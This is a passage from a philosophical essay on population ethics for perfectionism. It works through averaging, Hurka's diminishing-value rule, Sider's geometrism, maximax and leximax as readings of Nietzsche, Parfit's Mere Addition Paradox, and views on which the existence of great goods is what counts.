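The first term, c, is the same whatever we do. In the second term, T − nc is the sum of the differences between each new life's level and c. The number of new lives, n, also affects the denominator, N + n, but when N is huge, a few more or fewer new lives barely change it. So we rank the options by T − nc. This is the sum of the new lives' excellence above a neutral level, as in Broome's proposal, except that here the background sets the level.

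For example, suppose we must choose between adding one life at level 100 and adding ten lives, each at level 30. If nobody else ever exists, the average view favours the single life, by 100 to 30. But suppose there are also background lives with an average level of 10. The single life is 90 above that level, while the ten lives are 200 above it in total, so adding the ten lives gives the higher average if there are enough background lives. With six background lives, adding the single life still gives the higher average, about 22.9 compared with 22.5. With seven, adding the ten lives does, by about 21.8 to 21.3, and the same is true for every larger number.

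How large the background has to be depends on the options. An earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), compares two ways to improve a world with ten billion people at welfare level 1. We could raise them all to 1.5 or ensure that 10¹⁷ future people exist at level 2. With no background, averaging makes the second improvement about twice as valuable as the first. With 10¹³ background lives at an average of zero, the second is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰, it is about 40 million times as valuable, which is almost exactly what the matching summing rule implies.

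This is a problem for perfectionists who adopted averaging to ignore mere numbers. The 2020 paper puts the number of past mammals at no less than about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. If they all count, at levels close to zero, then c is also close to zero, and averaging hardly differs from summing. Adding two trillion lives at level 1 would then make the world better than adding ten billion at level 100 would, because a background of about two trillion lives at zero is enough to reverse the ranking. Counting a mouse as a small fraction of a life doesn't help much. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background still comes to about 2.3 × 10¹³.

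Averaging keeps its original appeal for longer if only humans count. The hundred billion or so people who have already lived are too few to reverse that ranking, and if their average is 10, extra lives at level 1 still make the world worse on the averaging view. But a perfectionist who values excellence in any kind of mind can't easily leave out every animal, since a crow that makes a tool has achieved something.

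The averager could also count only the part of the future that our choices can affect, which would exclude the Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is much harder to explain why we should improve our own part of the future if doing so makes the world as a whole worse. People who live at different times would also average over different populations, so two people who accept the same theory and know the same facts could work against each other.

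## Does each further excellent life count for less?

On the total view, the trillionth modest life adds as much value as the first, and on the average view, Adam and Eve should prefer to stay alone. In his 1983 article, Hurka tried to avoid both results by making the value of a further life depend on how many lives there already are. He observed that many of us think population growth is more valuable when the population is small than when it is large, even apart from how it affects existing people. His 1993 book defends a rule of this kind for excellence.

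Hurka supports this with an analogy, which Sider reports. We work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are so few of them. Perhaps the same is true of people. If hardly anyone exists, adding more people could improve the world a great deal, but in a crowded world only a rise in the average quality of life would make much difference.

The analogy gives the rule only limited support. The last few rhinos matter partly because the species would not exist without them, but this gives no reason to value the hundredth rhino more than the thousandth. Rarity also depends on how many there are of the same kind, so a rhino is rare however many sparrows there are. Hurka's rule counts all lives together, so a second physicist in a world with ten billion farmers adds no more than another farmer at the same level. A perfectionist who cares about rarity may want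 a separate count for each kind of excellence.

### One curve for each average level

Hurka presents the simpler version of his rule as a graph, with the number of lives on the horizontal axis and the value of the world on the vertical one. There is one curve for each average level, and each curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. To find the value of a world, we work out its average level, choose the curve for that average, and read off its height at the world's population. The formula given by Greaves, in *Population axiology*, is in our notation

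V = p̄ × f(n),

where p̄ is the average level and n is the number of lives. The function f keeps rising, but by less and less, towards a ceiling that it never reaches. If f(n) were simply n, this would be the total view, and if f were constant, it would be the average view.

One function with the right shape is f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α), whose ceiling is 1. α determines how quickly f approaches that ceiling. If α is 10 and the average level is 100, a world with one life has a value of 9.5, a world with two has 18.1, a world with ten has 63.2 and a world with thirty has 95.0, but no number of lives brings the value to 100. The curve for an average of 50 is half as high at every point. Two lives are worth nearly twice as much as one, so the rule is close to summing when there are very few people. Beyond thirty lives, further lives add little, and the rule is close to averaging.

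This rule gives a sensible answer about Adam and Eve, since the value of their world rises from 18.1 to 99.0 when they create a hundred people at level 99. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion lives at level 100 have a value of almost exactly 100, while a world of lives at level 1 always has a value below 1, however many lives it contains.

The ceiling limits what we can gain from more lives, but not from longer ones. If we sum the excellence within each life, someone who ties shoelaces for long enough can reach any level of excellence. Hurka raised this problem in 1982 for theories that sum happiness within lives and average it between them. These theories imply that, for any ideal life of finite length, some vastly longer life that was never more than barely good would be better. So a perfectionist who wants to avoid Parfit's Drab Eternity also needs a rule other than summing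 for combining the moments of a life.

### When an extra life makes the world worse

Adding a life raises f(n), but if the life is below the average, it lowers p̄. The world gets worse when the second effect is larger. With a little calculus, we can find roughly how high the new life has to be for the world to improve:

p* = p̄ × (1 − n f′(n) / f(n)),

where f′(n) is the slope of f. When n is small, f is almost a straight line, so n f′(n) is almost equal to f(n) and p* is close to zero. When n is large, the slope is close to zero and p* is close to the average. For example, suppose α is 10 and everyone is at level 100. If there are two people, a new life has to be at about level 10 to improve the world. If there are ten people, it has to be at about 42, if there are thirty, at about 85, and if there are a hundred, at almost 100.

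Sider says that Hurka accepts this consequence. Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, argues that we shouldn't. He thinks the compromise is no improvement on the total and average views, because it faces almost all the objections that are fatal to averaging, and others too. He prefers the total view because he thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is acceptable once we understand it properly.

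The case of the hermit and the Egyptians shows how the objections carry over. Sider starts with any world that an extra hermit would make worse on Hurka's rule, then imagines a second world that is the same except that it also contains ancient peoples with very low levels of excellence. Adding the hermit doesn't make the second world worse, so whether it is good to create the hermit still depends on how well the Egyptians lived.

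Whether an added life improves the world can also depend on how many Egyptians there were. On the average view, adding a hermit at level 50 to a world of people at level 100 makes that world worse, whether it has ten people or thirty. On Hurka's rule, with α at 10, adding the hermit makes the world better if it has ten people and worse if it has thirty.

I think Hudson is wrong that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on averaging, because it gets the Adam and Eve case right and averaging doesn't. It also fits the comparison with an anthology better, since a middling poem may improve a very short anthology and spoil a long one. But this doesn't fully answer the objection about the hermit, because a poem takes up pages in an anthology and the hermit takes up nothing comparable. Greaves points out that Hurka's rule also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, although, as with averaging, that matters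 less if lives can't have negative excellence.

### How quickly can value diminish?

With α at 10, a world of a hundred people is already large. The real world has had more than a hundred billion people, so a realistic α would have to be much higher. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) work out how high, starting from a judgement that most of us share. They ask whether people who reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion should be happier with rules of Hurka's kind, but they don't claim that we have to avoid that conclusion.

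Spears and Stefánsson ask us to imagine a vast and splendid future. In their example, 120 billion people have lived at welfare level 1, a billion have excellent lives by today's standards, at level 2, and a trillion future people will live at level 10. We then add one more person at level 2, such as a happy professor in a rich country today, without affecting anyone else. They expect us to agree that adding the professor doesn't make the world worse, even if later people have much better lives. With the exponential f above, Hurka's rule gives this result only if α is at least about 2.35 trillion.

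The formula for p* shows why α has to be so large. The average in the example is about 9, so the professor is at about 22 per cent of that. For p* to be that low, the population has to be less than about half of α, so f has to be well short of its ceiling even with more than a trillion people.

Spears and Stefánsson then return to Parfit's ten billion excellent lives and ask how many lives that are 1 per cent as good would outweigh them. The number is just over a trillion on the total view and about 1.30 trillion on Hurka's rule, with α at its lowest permitted value. They also test a rule by the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, which ranks lives from worst to best and gives the worst the most weight, and under which the number is about 1.13 trillion. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that anyone repelled by the total view should find these results repugnant too.

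The method comes from Matthew Rabin's work on risk. Rabin showed that someone who maximises expected utility, and always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. A preference that seems reasonable for small gambles therefore has extreme consequences for large ones. Similarly, if adding a single professor to a huge and splendid world is to count as an improvement, the value of each further excellent life can't diminish quickly at any point.

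The example uses welfare, but a perfectionist can't easily avoid the same problem. Multiplying every level by the same number doesn't change how Hurka's rule ranks worlds. If we multiply by fifty, the future people are at level 500 and the added person is at 100, the level of a Newton in our worked case. Hurka accepts that a worthwhile life can make a world worse, so he could say that the professor's life does. But an admirer of excellence would find it much harder to say that Newton made the world worse because people born later would do even better.

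Still, the figure of 1.30 trillion makes the result look more damaging than it is, because the gap between the two rules widens quickly. With α at 2.35 trillion, it takes about 4.4 trillion lives at level 1 to outweigh twenty billion at level 100, compared with just over two trillion on the total view. No number of lives at level 1 can outweigh 24 billion at level 100, and no number at level 0.4 can outweigh even the original ten billion. So a defender of Hurka's rule can accept the judgement about the professor and still disagree with the total view about many worlds not much larger than Parfit's.

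This defence depends on how many people there will be. If the future contained a thousand times as many lives, α would have to be about a thousand times larger, and it would take more than twenty trillion excellent lives to outweigh any number of lives at level 1. The figures also depend on the exponential f, which Spears and Stefánsson chose for illustration. A curve that bends early but keeps rising well past a trillion could do better, though choosing it for that reason would look rather contrived.

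Spears and Stefánsson mention another solution, which is to cap how much a single life can contribute. The professor would then be closer to the splendid future lives in contributive value, and the value of each further life could diminish faster. The drawback is that some very large gains to people who are already well off would add nothing to the value of the world. This seems worse for perfectionists than for utilitarians, because those gains would include the greatest possible achievements.

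### Discounting by rank

Sider wanted to show that a compromise can avoid Hudson's objection. His rule, geometrism, discounts each life according to its rank:

V = p₁ + p₂/r + p₃/r² + … + pₙ/rⁿ⁻¹,

where p₁ is the best life and r is a number greater than 1. Sider has a second sum for lives with negative welfare, starting with the worst, but we can leave it out if excellence is never negative.

Suppose there are three lives, at levels 100, 60 and 30, and r is 1.5. Their contributions are 100, 40 and about 13.3, so the world's value is 153.3. Now add a life at level 45. It takes third place and contributes 20, while the life at level 30 drops to fourth place and contributes only 8.9. The world's value rises to 168.9, even though the new life is below the old average of about 63 and reduces the contribution of the life at level 30.

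Sider proves that adding a life with a positive level always raises the total. Every place in the ranking then has a level at least as high as before (third place, for instance, goes from 30 to 45), and the extra place at the end adds a positive amount. So the hermit always improves the world, whatever the Egyptians were like. Geometrism is still a compromise in Hudson's sense, because it is close to summing when there are few people and r is near 1, while in very large worlds where everyone is equal, value is almost proportional to the average.

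The rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because the discounts grow fast enough to put a limit on the sum. If everyone is at level k, adding more people brings the value closer and closer to

k × r/(r − 1),

but never beyond it. With r at 1.5, the limit is 3k, so one life at level 3 is better than any number of lives at level 1. With r at 1.1, the limit is 11k.

Sider doesn't endorse geometrism, though, partly because it gives extreme results about distribution. Greaves illustrates this with Jim, at level 100, and Bob, at 20. If 40 units go from Jim to Bob, so that both are at 60, geometrism counts this as a loss. With r at 1.5, the value of their world falls from 113.3 to 100. Even if both end up at 65, which raises the total from 120 to 130, the value is only 108.3. Greaves thinks this is unacceptable, because hardly anyone believes that making welfare more unequal is good in itself. Spears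 and Stefánsson leave geometrism out of their study for the same reason.

This objection is weaker for excellence. Someone who agrees with Nagel that a society should foster the best may prefer a composer at 100 and a beginner at 20 to two composers at 65. But geometrism can favor the best to a degree that few admirers of excellence would accept. Suppose r is only 1.001, and that of our eight billion people, ten thousand are at level 100 and everyone else is at 10. Raising everyone else from 10 to 20 would then add less than 0.5 to the value of the world, while raising the single best life by one unit would add 1.

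If we choose an r even closer to 1, such as 1.00000000001, the eight-billionth life still counts for about 92 per cent as much as the best, and no number of lives at level 1 can outweigh ten billion at level 100. So at this scale we can treat people almost equally and still avoid Parfit's example. But the trillionth life would count for less than a hundredth of one per cent of its level. As with α, whether a value of r seems reasonable depends on the size of the population.

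Sider's other reason is that a variant of the hermit argument still works. Suppose we can create two hermits, either at levels 80 and 20 or at levels 60 and 52. With r at 1.5 and nobody else in the world, the more equal pair is better, by 94.7 to 93.3. But if a single Egyptian potter once lived at level 40, the unequal pair is better, by 115.6 to 112.4. The potter ranks above the hermit at level 20, whose life therefore counts for less, but below both hermits in the more equal pair. So even though the Egyptians can no longer make it bad to create a hermit, they can still determine which hermits we should create.

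### From summing to maximax

By changing r, we can move between two very different theories. As r approaches 1, the discounts disappear and geometrism becomes the total view. As r grows, the lives below first place count for less and less, and the value of the world approaches the level of its best life. That is maximax, the rule associated with Nietzsche. For example, we can compare a world with one great life and three modest ones with a world of three good lives:

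| r | 100, 20, 20, 20 | 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the total view) | 160 | 180 |
| 1.1 | 149.7 | 164.1 |
| 1.5 | 128.1 | 126.7 |
| 2 | 117.5 | 105 |
| 10 | 102.2 | 66.6 |
| No upper limit (maximax) | 100 | 60 |

The three good lives are better when r is low, but the order reverses just before r reaches 1.5. Sider thinks the most plausible versions have r close to 1, and so are nearer to the total view.

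Geometrism never quite becomes maximax, because lower-ranked lives always keep some weight. If two worlds have equally good best lives, the second-best lives can still determine which world ranks higher, and if those are equal too, the third-best can. For any two worlds, geometrism therefore gives the same ranking as leximax once r is large enough.

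## Does only the best life count?

Unlike geometrism, maximax gives no weight at all to lives below the top. The value of a world is the level of its best life:

V = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

Hurka chose the name "maximax" to contrast with maximin, John Rawls's principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

One variant counts the best few lives, so that V is the sum of the top k levels. Higher levels in some of these lives can then make up for a lower level in another. If k is 3, a world with levels 100, 90 and 90 scores 280 and beats one with levels 105, 80 and 80, which scores 265 despite having the best life. But any choice of k creates a sharp cutoff. If k is 100, the 101st life counts for nothing, even if it is barely below the 100th. Hurka writes of a society's few most perfect members and doesn't give a number.

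If we average the top one per cent to avoid choosing a number, adding ordinary people can make the world worse, even though the rule was supposed to ignore them. Suppose there are a thousand people, ten at level 100 and the rest at level 10. The average of the top one per cent is 100. If a hundred more people at level 10 are added, the top one per cent has to include an eleventh person, who is at level 10, and the average drops to about 91.8.

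The other variant is leximax, under which we compare two worlds' best lives, then their second-best lives, and so on until we find a difference, counting a missing life as zero. So a world with lives at levels 100 and 50 beats one with 100, 40, 40 and 40, which beats one with 100 and 40, which beats one with 100 alone. Maximax ranks all four equally. Hurka considers attributing leximax to Nietzsche but thinks plain maximax is closer to Nietzsche's view, because Nietzsche seems to give the achievements of lesser people no value, even when the best are already as excellent as they can be.

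### Three passages in Nietzsche

Hurka finds maximax in Nietzsche's work from the early essays to the late notes. In section 6 of *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), Nietzsche says that mankind "must work continually at the production of individual great men" and has no other task. He adds that an individual life can have the highest value only if we live for the good of the rarest and most valuable people, not the majority.

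In section 258 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche says that a healthy aristocracy sees itself as the meaning and justification of its society. It therefore "accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of untold human beings", whom it has to turn into slaves and instruments. In a note at the end of the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), he calls the good of the majority and the good of the few opposite viewpoints of value. He leaves it to naive English biologists to assume that the majority's good is higher.

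Some commentators have tried to explain these passages without maximax. Walter Kaufmann suggested that Nietzsche cares about the best people because he thinks most lives have zero value, so adding more of them doesn't raise the total. If that were right, Nietzsche could be summing. Hurka replies that the aristocracy in *Beyond Good and Evil* reduces people to incomplete human beings. This denies them some excellence they could otherwise have had, so their lives would have had more than zero value without the aristocracy.

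James Conant suggests instead that great people matter as models who inspire everyone else to live better. Hurka objects that Conant stops quoting the Schopenhauer passage mid-sentence, just before Nietzsche says not to live for the majority, who are individually the least valuable. Conant also thinks "specimen" mistranslates Nietzsche's word *Exemplar*, which he takes to mean a creative genius whom all can imitate. But half a page earlier, Nietzsche uses the same word for ordinary members of animal and plant species.

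Another worry is that maximax gives rarity no value. A world whose best life is at level 100 has a value of 100 whether one person or a billion people reach that level. But Hassan, in *Does Rarity Confer Value?*, points out that Nietzsche often associates greatness with being rare or exceptional. If Nietzsche thought rarity was part of what made great people valuable, he would have to think the billionth Goethe worth less than the first, and he would need a more complicated formula.

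### Why maximax isn't egoism

Hurka reads Nietzsche as giving everyone the same goal, which is to make the best lives as excellent as possible. On this reading, people have to pursue the goal in different ways. The best should mostly concentrate on their own work, while everyone else should help them, even if that means achieving less excellence themselves. Most commentators instead take Nietzsche's frequent praise of egoism as telling each person to pursue their own excellence, which Hurka thinks is a mistake.

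For example, suppose Goethe's secretary could either write a modest book, which would raise him from level 12 to 20, or spend those years copying manuscripts, which would raise Goethe from 100 to 100.5. An egoistic secretary would write the book, but one who accepts maximax would copy the manuscripts, and he and Goethe would agree about what he should do.

Hurka has some textual support for this. In *The Will to Power*, a collection of notes, Nietzsche says that a person's egoism is worth only as much as the person. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he expects lesser people to sacrifice themselves, and his Zarathustra loves those who work to build a house for the superman. Nietzsche also thinks the best have duties to one another, which makes sense if the excellence of the best few matters, not just one person's.

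This makes it harder to explain why the secretary should accept the goal. Katsafanas (2009), in a review of *Nietzsche and Morality*, objects that Hurka doesn't say why we should care whether somebody else's life has the features Nietzsche admires. The secretary's own excellence is part of what he promotes on the total view, but not under maximax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a perfectionist theory sacrifices people with little potential, they at least contribute to a goal they should share if they accept the theory, though that won't reassure anyone still deciding whether to accept it.

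Nietzsche doesn't seem to apply maximax within a life. Zarathustra tells people to die at the right time, and not to be like apples that stay on the branch long after they taste best. If only the best moments of a life counted, living on after them would not make the life worse. Hurka thinks these remarks are closer to averaging across moments, though he doesn't want to attribute a precise rule to Nietzsche on such slight evidence. A Nietzschean who uses maximax across persons but averaging within a life also has to answer Hurka's question of why we should treat persons and moments differently.

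### Did Nietzsche hold this view?

Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as perfectionist*, argues that none of the three passages supports maximax. *Schopenhauer as Educator* is an early work, written when Nietzsche still thought that nature had a metaphysical goal, to know itself, and that great people fulfilled it. He later gave this up. Even there, he tells each of us to promote the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us", so he isn't telling ordinary people to disregard their own good. This seems to be Rutherford's best textual point, because under maximax the artist within an ordinary person has no value except as a help to somebody greater.

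Rutherford thinks Nietzsche is only describing how uncorrupted aristocrats see their place in the world in the passage about aristocracy. The people they oppressed saw it differently, as the French Revolution showed. This reading is less convincing, because Nietzsche calls such an aristocracy good and healthy, which isn't neutral. Still, we can think a belief is a sign of health in those who hold it without sharing it.

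As for the note in the *Genealogy*, Rutherford says that the whole essay is about the diversity of viewpoints of value, and that this diversity doesn't imply that one of them is superior. This seems right. Nietzsche refuses to assume that the good of the majority is higher, but that isn't the same as saying the good of the few is higher. Rutherford allows that other passages might support maximax. Hurka cites several from *The Will to Power*, including one in which Nietzsche calls the herd a means and nothing more, but Nietzsche didn't publish those notes himself.

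Rutherford also objects more generally that Hurka is looking for a true moral theory in a writer who is comparing perspectives. On his reading, Nietzsche thinks that nature has no value in itself and that human beings create all value through their emotional responses. If so, there is no standard by which everyone ought to judge how good a life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy* lists, among the assumptions behind the kind of morality Nietzsche criticises, that people are similar enough for one moral code to suit them all. Hurka's version of maximax gives Goethe and his secretary different things to do, but it applies to both and gives them the same goal.

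Rutherford thinks this shared goal is the most serious problem. He sees no evidence for it in Nietzsche, and he finds it ironic that Hurka attributes it to Nietzsche, because Nietzsche attacks moralities that require people to sacrifice their own good for others. Maximax requires this sacrifice of almost everyone, since they must serve the best people, who have no duty to serve them in return.

Hurka could reply that Nietzsche objects to self-sacrifice only when great people do it, since he seems to welcome it from everyone else in *Beyond Good and Evil* and *Zarathustra*. Rutherford's charge is therefore strongest if Nietzsche objected to self-sacrifice as such, and it isn't clear from the texts whether he did. In Rutherford's own interpretation, perfectionism is the outlook of a "noble type" who adopts an ideal for their own life that nobody else can share, and measures everything else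 by it. If Nietzsche was a perfectionist in this sense, he had no rule for ranking worlds, because different people's lives could not be compared on a common scale.

### Everyone below the top

Maximax could still be the right rule even if Nietzsche never held it. Hurka thinks it is completely implausible when applied to happiness, since nobody believes that a society should make its happiest members as happy as possible and ignore the rest. But he thinks it has a real, though disturbing, appeal when applied to excellence. People sometimes judge civilisations this way, admiring ancient Athens for its philosophers and playwrights without asking how much the average Athenian knew.

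The view may also appeal because great talents seem to matter more. Hurka (2014), in *satisficing and substantive values*, says the duty to develop one's own talents is more plausibly stronger for people with more talent than weaker, even if we set aside what a Bach or an Einstein does for other people. He sees something like this in Nietzsche's emphasis on the most excellent. But someone can agree that a Bach who never composes does a greater wrong than a lazy amateur without agreeing that the amateur's music is worth nothing.

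In his 1993 book, Hurka examines maximax but prefers the rule with diminishing value. According to Haji, the book's fundamental principle is to promote the greatest development of all humans. Hurka does suggest there that egalitarian principles are less plausible for excellence than for happiness, but he later says this may be wrong, because it makes moral sense to want the least excellent people to become as excellent as possible.

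Our worked case makes it easy to see why he didn't adopt the rule. According to maximax, the world would be no better if every human except the one at level 100 rose to 99, and no worse if they all fell to zero. Leximax gives the right answer in both cases. But under both rules, the world would be better if the best life rose from 100 to 100.001 while everyone else fell to zero.

Defenders of aristocracy have often said that some people are naturally much more able than others. Hurka wonders whether this claim could justify as much inequality as these writers wanted, or whether the writers were tacitly relying on something like maximax. Maximax can justify great inequality even when talents are equal. Suppose ten equally gifted pupils share a hundred lessons, and a pupil's level is ten times the square root of the number of lessons they receive. If each has ten lessons, they all reach about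 31.6, and the sum is about 316. If one pupil has all hundred, that pupil reaches 100 and the others stay at zero, so the sum is 100. Under maximax, we should pick a pupil arbitrarily and give them every lesson.

A defender of maximax could reply that we rarely know in advance who will be the best. If each child has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out to be a genius, educating ten thousand children gives us only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, while educating a million gives us about a 63 per cent chance. Geniuses also need farmers, teachers and rivals. So in practice, maximax may give us reason to educate and feed a great many people. But these are only reasons to use people as means, and they stop applying to anyone the best no longer need.

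Maximax also requires more precision than we are likely to have. Nobody could use Hurka's rough criteria to tell a life at 100 from a life at 100.001. The ranking can become circular if we take the natural step of treating the best lives in two worlds as tied when they are close, and then comparing the second-best. If lives within 1.5 units of each other count as tied, a world with levels 101 and 20 beats one with 102 and 10, and a world with 100 and 30 beats the one with 101 and 20. But the world with 102 and 10 beats the one with 100 and 30, because their best lives are two units apart.

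### Beating the record

If we apply maximax timelessly, only the best life in all of history counts, so later lives add nothing unless one surpasses it. Suppose Newton's life is the best so far, at level 100. A thousand years of great scientists at level 99 would then add no value to the world, and human extinction tomorrow would be no loss unless someone would eventually have surpassed him.

The problem with the Egyptians also arises under maximax. Creating a hermit never makes the world worse, but a hermit at level 80 makes it better if the best Egyptian was at 70 and makes no difference if the best Egyptian was at 90. So the value of the hermit's work still depends on people who have nothing to do with the hermit.

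A fixed record also favours long shots too much. Suppose we can fund either a scientist who will certainly reach level 99 or one who has a 1 per cent chance of reaching 101 and will otherwise achieve nothing. If the record is 100, the first scientist adds nothing and the second adds 0.01 in expectation. If we want to maximise expected value, we should fund the second, who will almost certainly achieve nothing.

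We could instead count the best person alive at each time, and then add up the times. Each generation would need its own great people, and Newton's excellence wouldn't stop his successors' from counting. But this changes which careers we should support. Suppose one composer achieves 10 units of excellence in the first decade and 2 in the second, and another achieves 6 and then 9. If we sum within lives, their careers are worth 12 and 15, so the timeless value is 15. The time-slice value is 10 plus 9, or 19, although nobody has a career worth 19. This version is also hard to apply to achievements that take decades, which Hurka thinks are among the most valuable, because it isn't clear how much of a forty-year project belongs to any one moment. Like time-slice averaging, it also favours a long enough history of mediocre people over a short, splendid one.

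Leximax deals with the record more neatly. Newton appears on both lists whatever we do, so he cancels out, and we compare only the lives that our choice affects. A future whose best life is at 99 is better than one whose best life is at 98, however great the dead were. The ancient Egyptians cancel out in the same way, so leximax also avoids Sider's problem about which of two pairs of hermits to create. It prefers hermits at levels 80 and 20 to hermits at 60 and 52 whether or not there was ever a potter at 40. The drawback is that no gain to the lesser hermit, short of overtaking the better one, could make up for the better hermit's smallest loss.

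### The Mere Addition Paradox

The best argument for giving the top such priority may be that it solves a famous puzzle. Parfit compares several possible populations in what he calls the Mere Addition Paradox. His diagrams show how well off people are, but we can give them numbers and treat the numbers as levels of excellence:

| World | First group of ten billion | Second group of ten billion | Sum, in billions |
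|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | does not exist | 1,000 |
| A+ | 100 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Divided B | 80 | 80 | 1,600 |

The Atlantic separates the two groups in A+ and Divided B, as in Parfit's example of the Americas. World B is the same as Divided B, except that people have crossed the ocean.

Most of us believe that A+ isn't worse than A, because it differs only in having extra people whose lives are well worth living. Most of us also believe that Divided B is better than A+, because the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses and the inequality disappears. Whether an ocean separates the two groups makes no difference to how good the world is, so B is also better than A+. Since A+ isn't worse than A, B isn't worse than A either. But most of us believe that B *is* worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A, and these beliefs can't all be true.

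The total view rejects the claim that B is worse than A, and the average view rejects the claim that A+ isn't worse than A. Maximax accepts both claims but denies that Divided B is better than A+. It assigns A and A+ a value of 100 each, and B only 80. Leximax goes further and ranks A+ above A.

Parfit thinks this way out commits us to the Elitist View, on which the condition of the best-off people matters most. He asks us to imagine two people, Rich and Poor, who can't communicate with each other. We can either benefit Rich or give a greater benefit to Poor. Most of us think it would be better to benefit Poor, but an elitist has to say that we should benefit Rich. In another version of the paradox, the people in the second group are worse off because they are deaf, and then a cure becomes available that would help them more than it would harm the first group. If the condition of the best-off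 matters most, curing them makes the world worse.

Parfit has a second paradox, which works much like Huemer's argument and which he thinks is harder to answer than his first. Everyone in A+ rises to level 105, and a vast number of extra people are added at level 45, giving a population he calls Alpha. Then the best-off people lose a little, and an equally large group of worse-off people gains much more. If every step of these two kinds is an improvement, repeating them leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

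An elitist can accept the move from A+ to Alpha, because the best lives get better. But an elitist has to reject the second step, even if the best-off fall only from 105 to 104 and billions of others gain far more. Parfit says that only an extreme elitist would deny that this is an improvement. He prefers to appeal to the loss of the best things in life. He sometimes finds that view crazy, but he says that, unlike the Elitist View, it isn't "morally monstrous".

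Parfit's charge is easier to answer if maximax applies only to excellence. A perfectionist could use maximax to compare how excellent people's lives are, and still think that we should cure the deaf because it would make *their* lives go better. But then maximax doesn't solve Parfit's paradox, because the paradox arises again for well-being and needs a different solution there. To solve the whole problem, maximax has to apply to well-being too, where Parfit's charge is hardest to resist.

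### Nagel and the superman

A society can care about greatness without accepting maximax, because milder views also favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "superman" version of perfectionism, which gives absolute weight to people such as Socrates or Goethe and no weight to the rest of humanity, from "prioritarian" versions, the weighted sums that favour greater excellence. Maximax is a superman view. Leximax is harder to classify, because it gives everyone's excellence some value but never lets gains lower down make up for a loss at the top.

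The encyclopedia places Nagel on the prioritarian side. He thinks that fostering the best requires specialisation, different levels of education and unequal accomplishment. But he calls this aim "just as important as the widespread dissemination of what is merely good enough", so it can't have absolute priority over that dissemination.

Under both maximax and leximax, a city with money for a hundred music teachers should give them all to its most gifted violinist if the hundredth would improve her playing even slightly. Nagel, by contrast, can say that the city should have a conservatoire that most children will never get into and should also teach the other children to play. His objection to closing the conservatoire just because not everyone can attend gives him no reason to close the ordinary schools.

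The milder view is less precise. We can't work out from Nagel's remarks how many teachers the conservatoire should get, whereas maximax always gives a definite answer when we know the levels. A weighted sum can also give a definite answer, but only after somebody has chosen the weights. Unlike maximax and leximax, a sum with finite weights still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. So a perfectionist who finds maximax too extreme but wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion needs another way to protect the best things. Nagel's examples suggest one. He worries that haute cuisine and exquisite houses will disappear, and we can regret their disappearance without thinking that the people who enjoy them matter more than anyone else.

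## Is it enough that the greatest goods exist at all?

Nagel's worry that haute cuisine will disappear is about the good itself rather than the people who dine on it. A perfectionist could likewise rank worlds by which great goods they contain instead of by how excellent their people are. But "the great goods matter most" can mean several things.

Someone who says that a world without great music would be a terrible loss might hold any of three views. One is that great goods have lexical priority, so that no number of catchy jingles could make up for the loss of one great symphony. That leaves open whether a second great symphony is worth as much as the first. On the single-peak view, the first is worth more, though perhaps enough jingles could outweigh it. On the existence view, a second great symphony adds nothing once the world has one.

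### Being first

Hurka considers the single-peak view in his 1993 book. Like the rule he defends there, it makes the value of a person's achievements depend on what else the world contains. But Hurka's rule counts all lives together, while the single-peak view counts each good separately, so on that view the first physicist in a world of ten billion farmers could still add a great deal of value.

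In the simplest version, the first achievement of a good adds *a* and each later one adds a smaller amount, *b*. If *m* people achieve the same good, their achievements are together worth

a + (m − 1)b.

If *a* is 100 and *b* is 1, the first proof of a theorem adds 100, and ten people who later prove it independently add 10 in total.

The view that it is enough for a great good to exist once is attractive for exploration and discovery. Some people have climbed Everest by harder routes than Hillary and Tenzing took in 1953, but nobody else can be the first to reach the summit. In mathematics, only the first proof settles a question. Hurka's criteria in *Value Theory* don't capture the value of being first, because someone who rediscovers a physical law knows as much as the discoverer did and may have gone through just as many steps. The two can have the same level of perfection, so anyone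 who values firsts must value something besides that level.

The view is much less attractive for friendship. Hardly anyone thinks that a deep friendship today matters less because people in ancient Sumer had deep friendships too. Understanding seems more like friendship than mountaineering, since a student who grasps why planets move in ellipses gains no less because Kepler grasped it first.

Even for discoveries, the view can make the value of someone's work depend on things that have nothing to do with them. Leibniz developed the calculus some years after Newton, who had not yet published his own version. On the single-peak view, Leibniz added less to the world because of Newton's unpublished papers, and he would have added more if Newton had died before writing them. Similarly, all of human mathematics would add less if a civilisation in another galaxy had proved every theorem before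 we did. This is a milder form of the problem of the hermit and the Egyptians, because the hermit's theorems now count for less only if the Egyptians proved them too. The quality of the Egyptians' pottery no longer matters.

On the single-peak view, too, enough lesser achievements can outweigh a great one. With *a* at 100 and *b* at 1, a hundred and one people who each rediscover an old theorem add more than someone who proves an equally important new one. Making *b* smaller only raises the number of rediscoveries required. To avoid this result, we have to set *b* at zero, cap the total that later achievements can add, or give firsts lexical priority.

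### Counting each good once

Setting *b* at zero for every supreme good gives the existence view. Suppose there are k kinds of supreme good, each with a threshold that a life has to reach in order to realise it. The value of a world is then

V = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₖxₖ,

where each v is the value of one kind of good, and the x beside it is 1 if at least one life reaches the threshold and 0 if none does. In the strictest version, nothing else counts. A more moderate version uses lesser goods to break ties, so that the supreme goods also have lexical priority.

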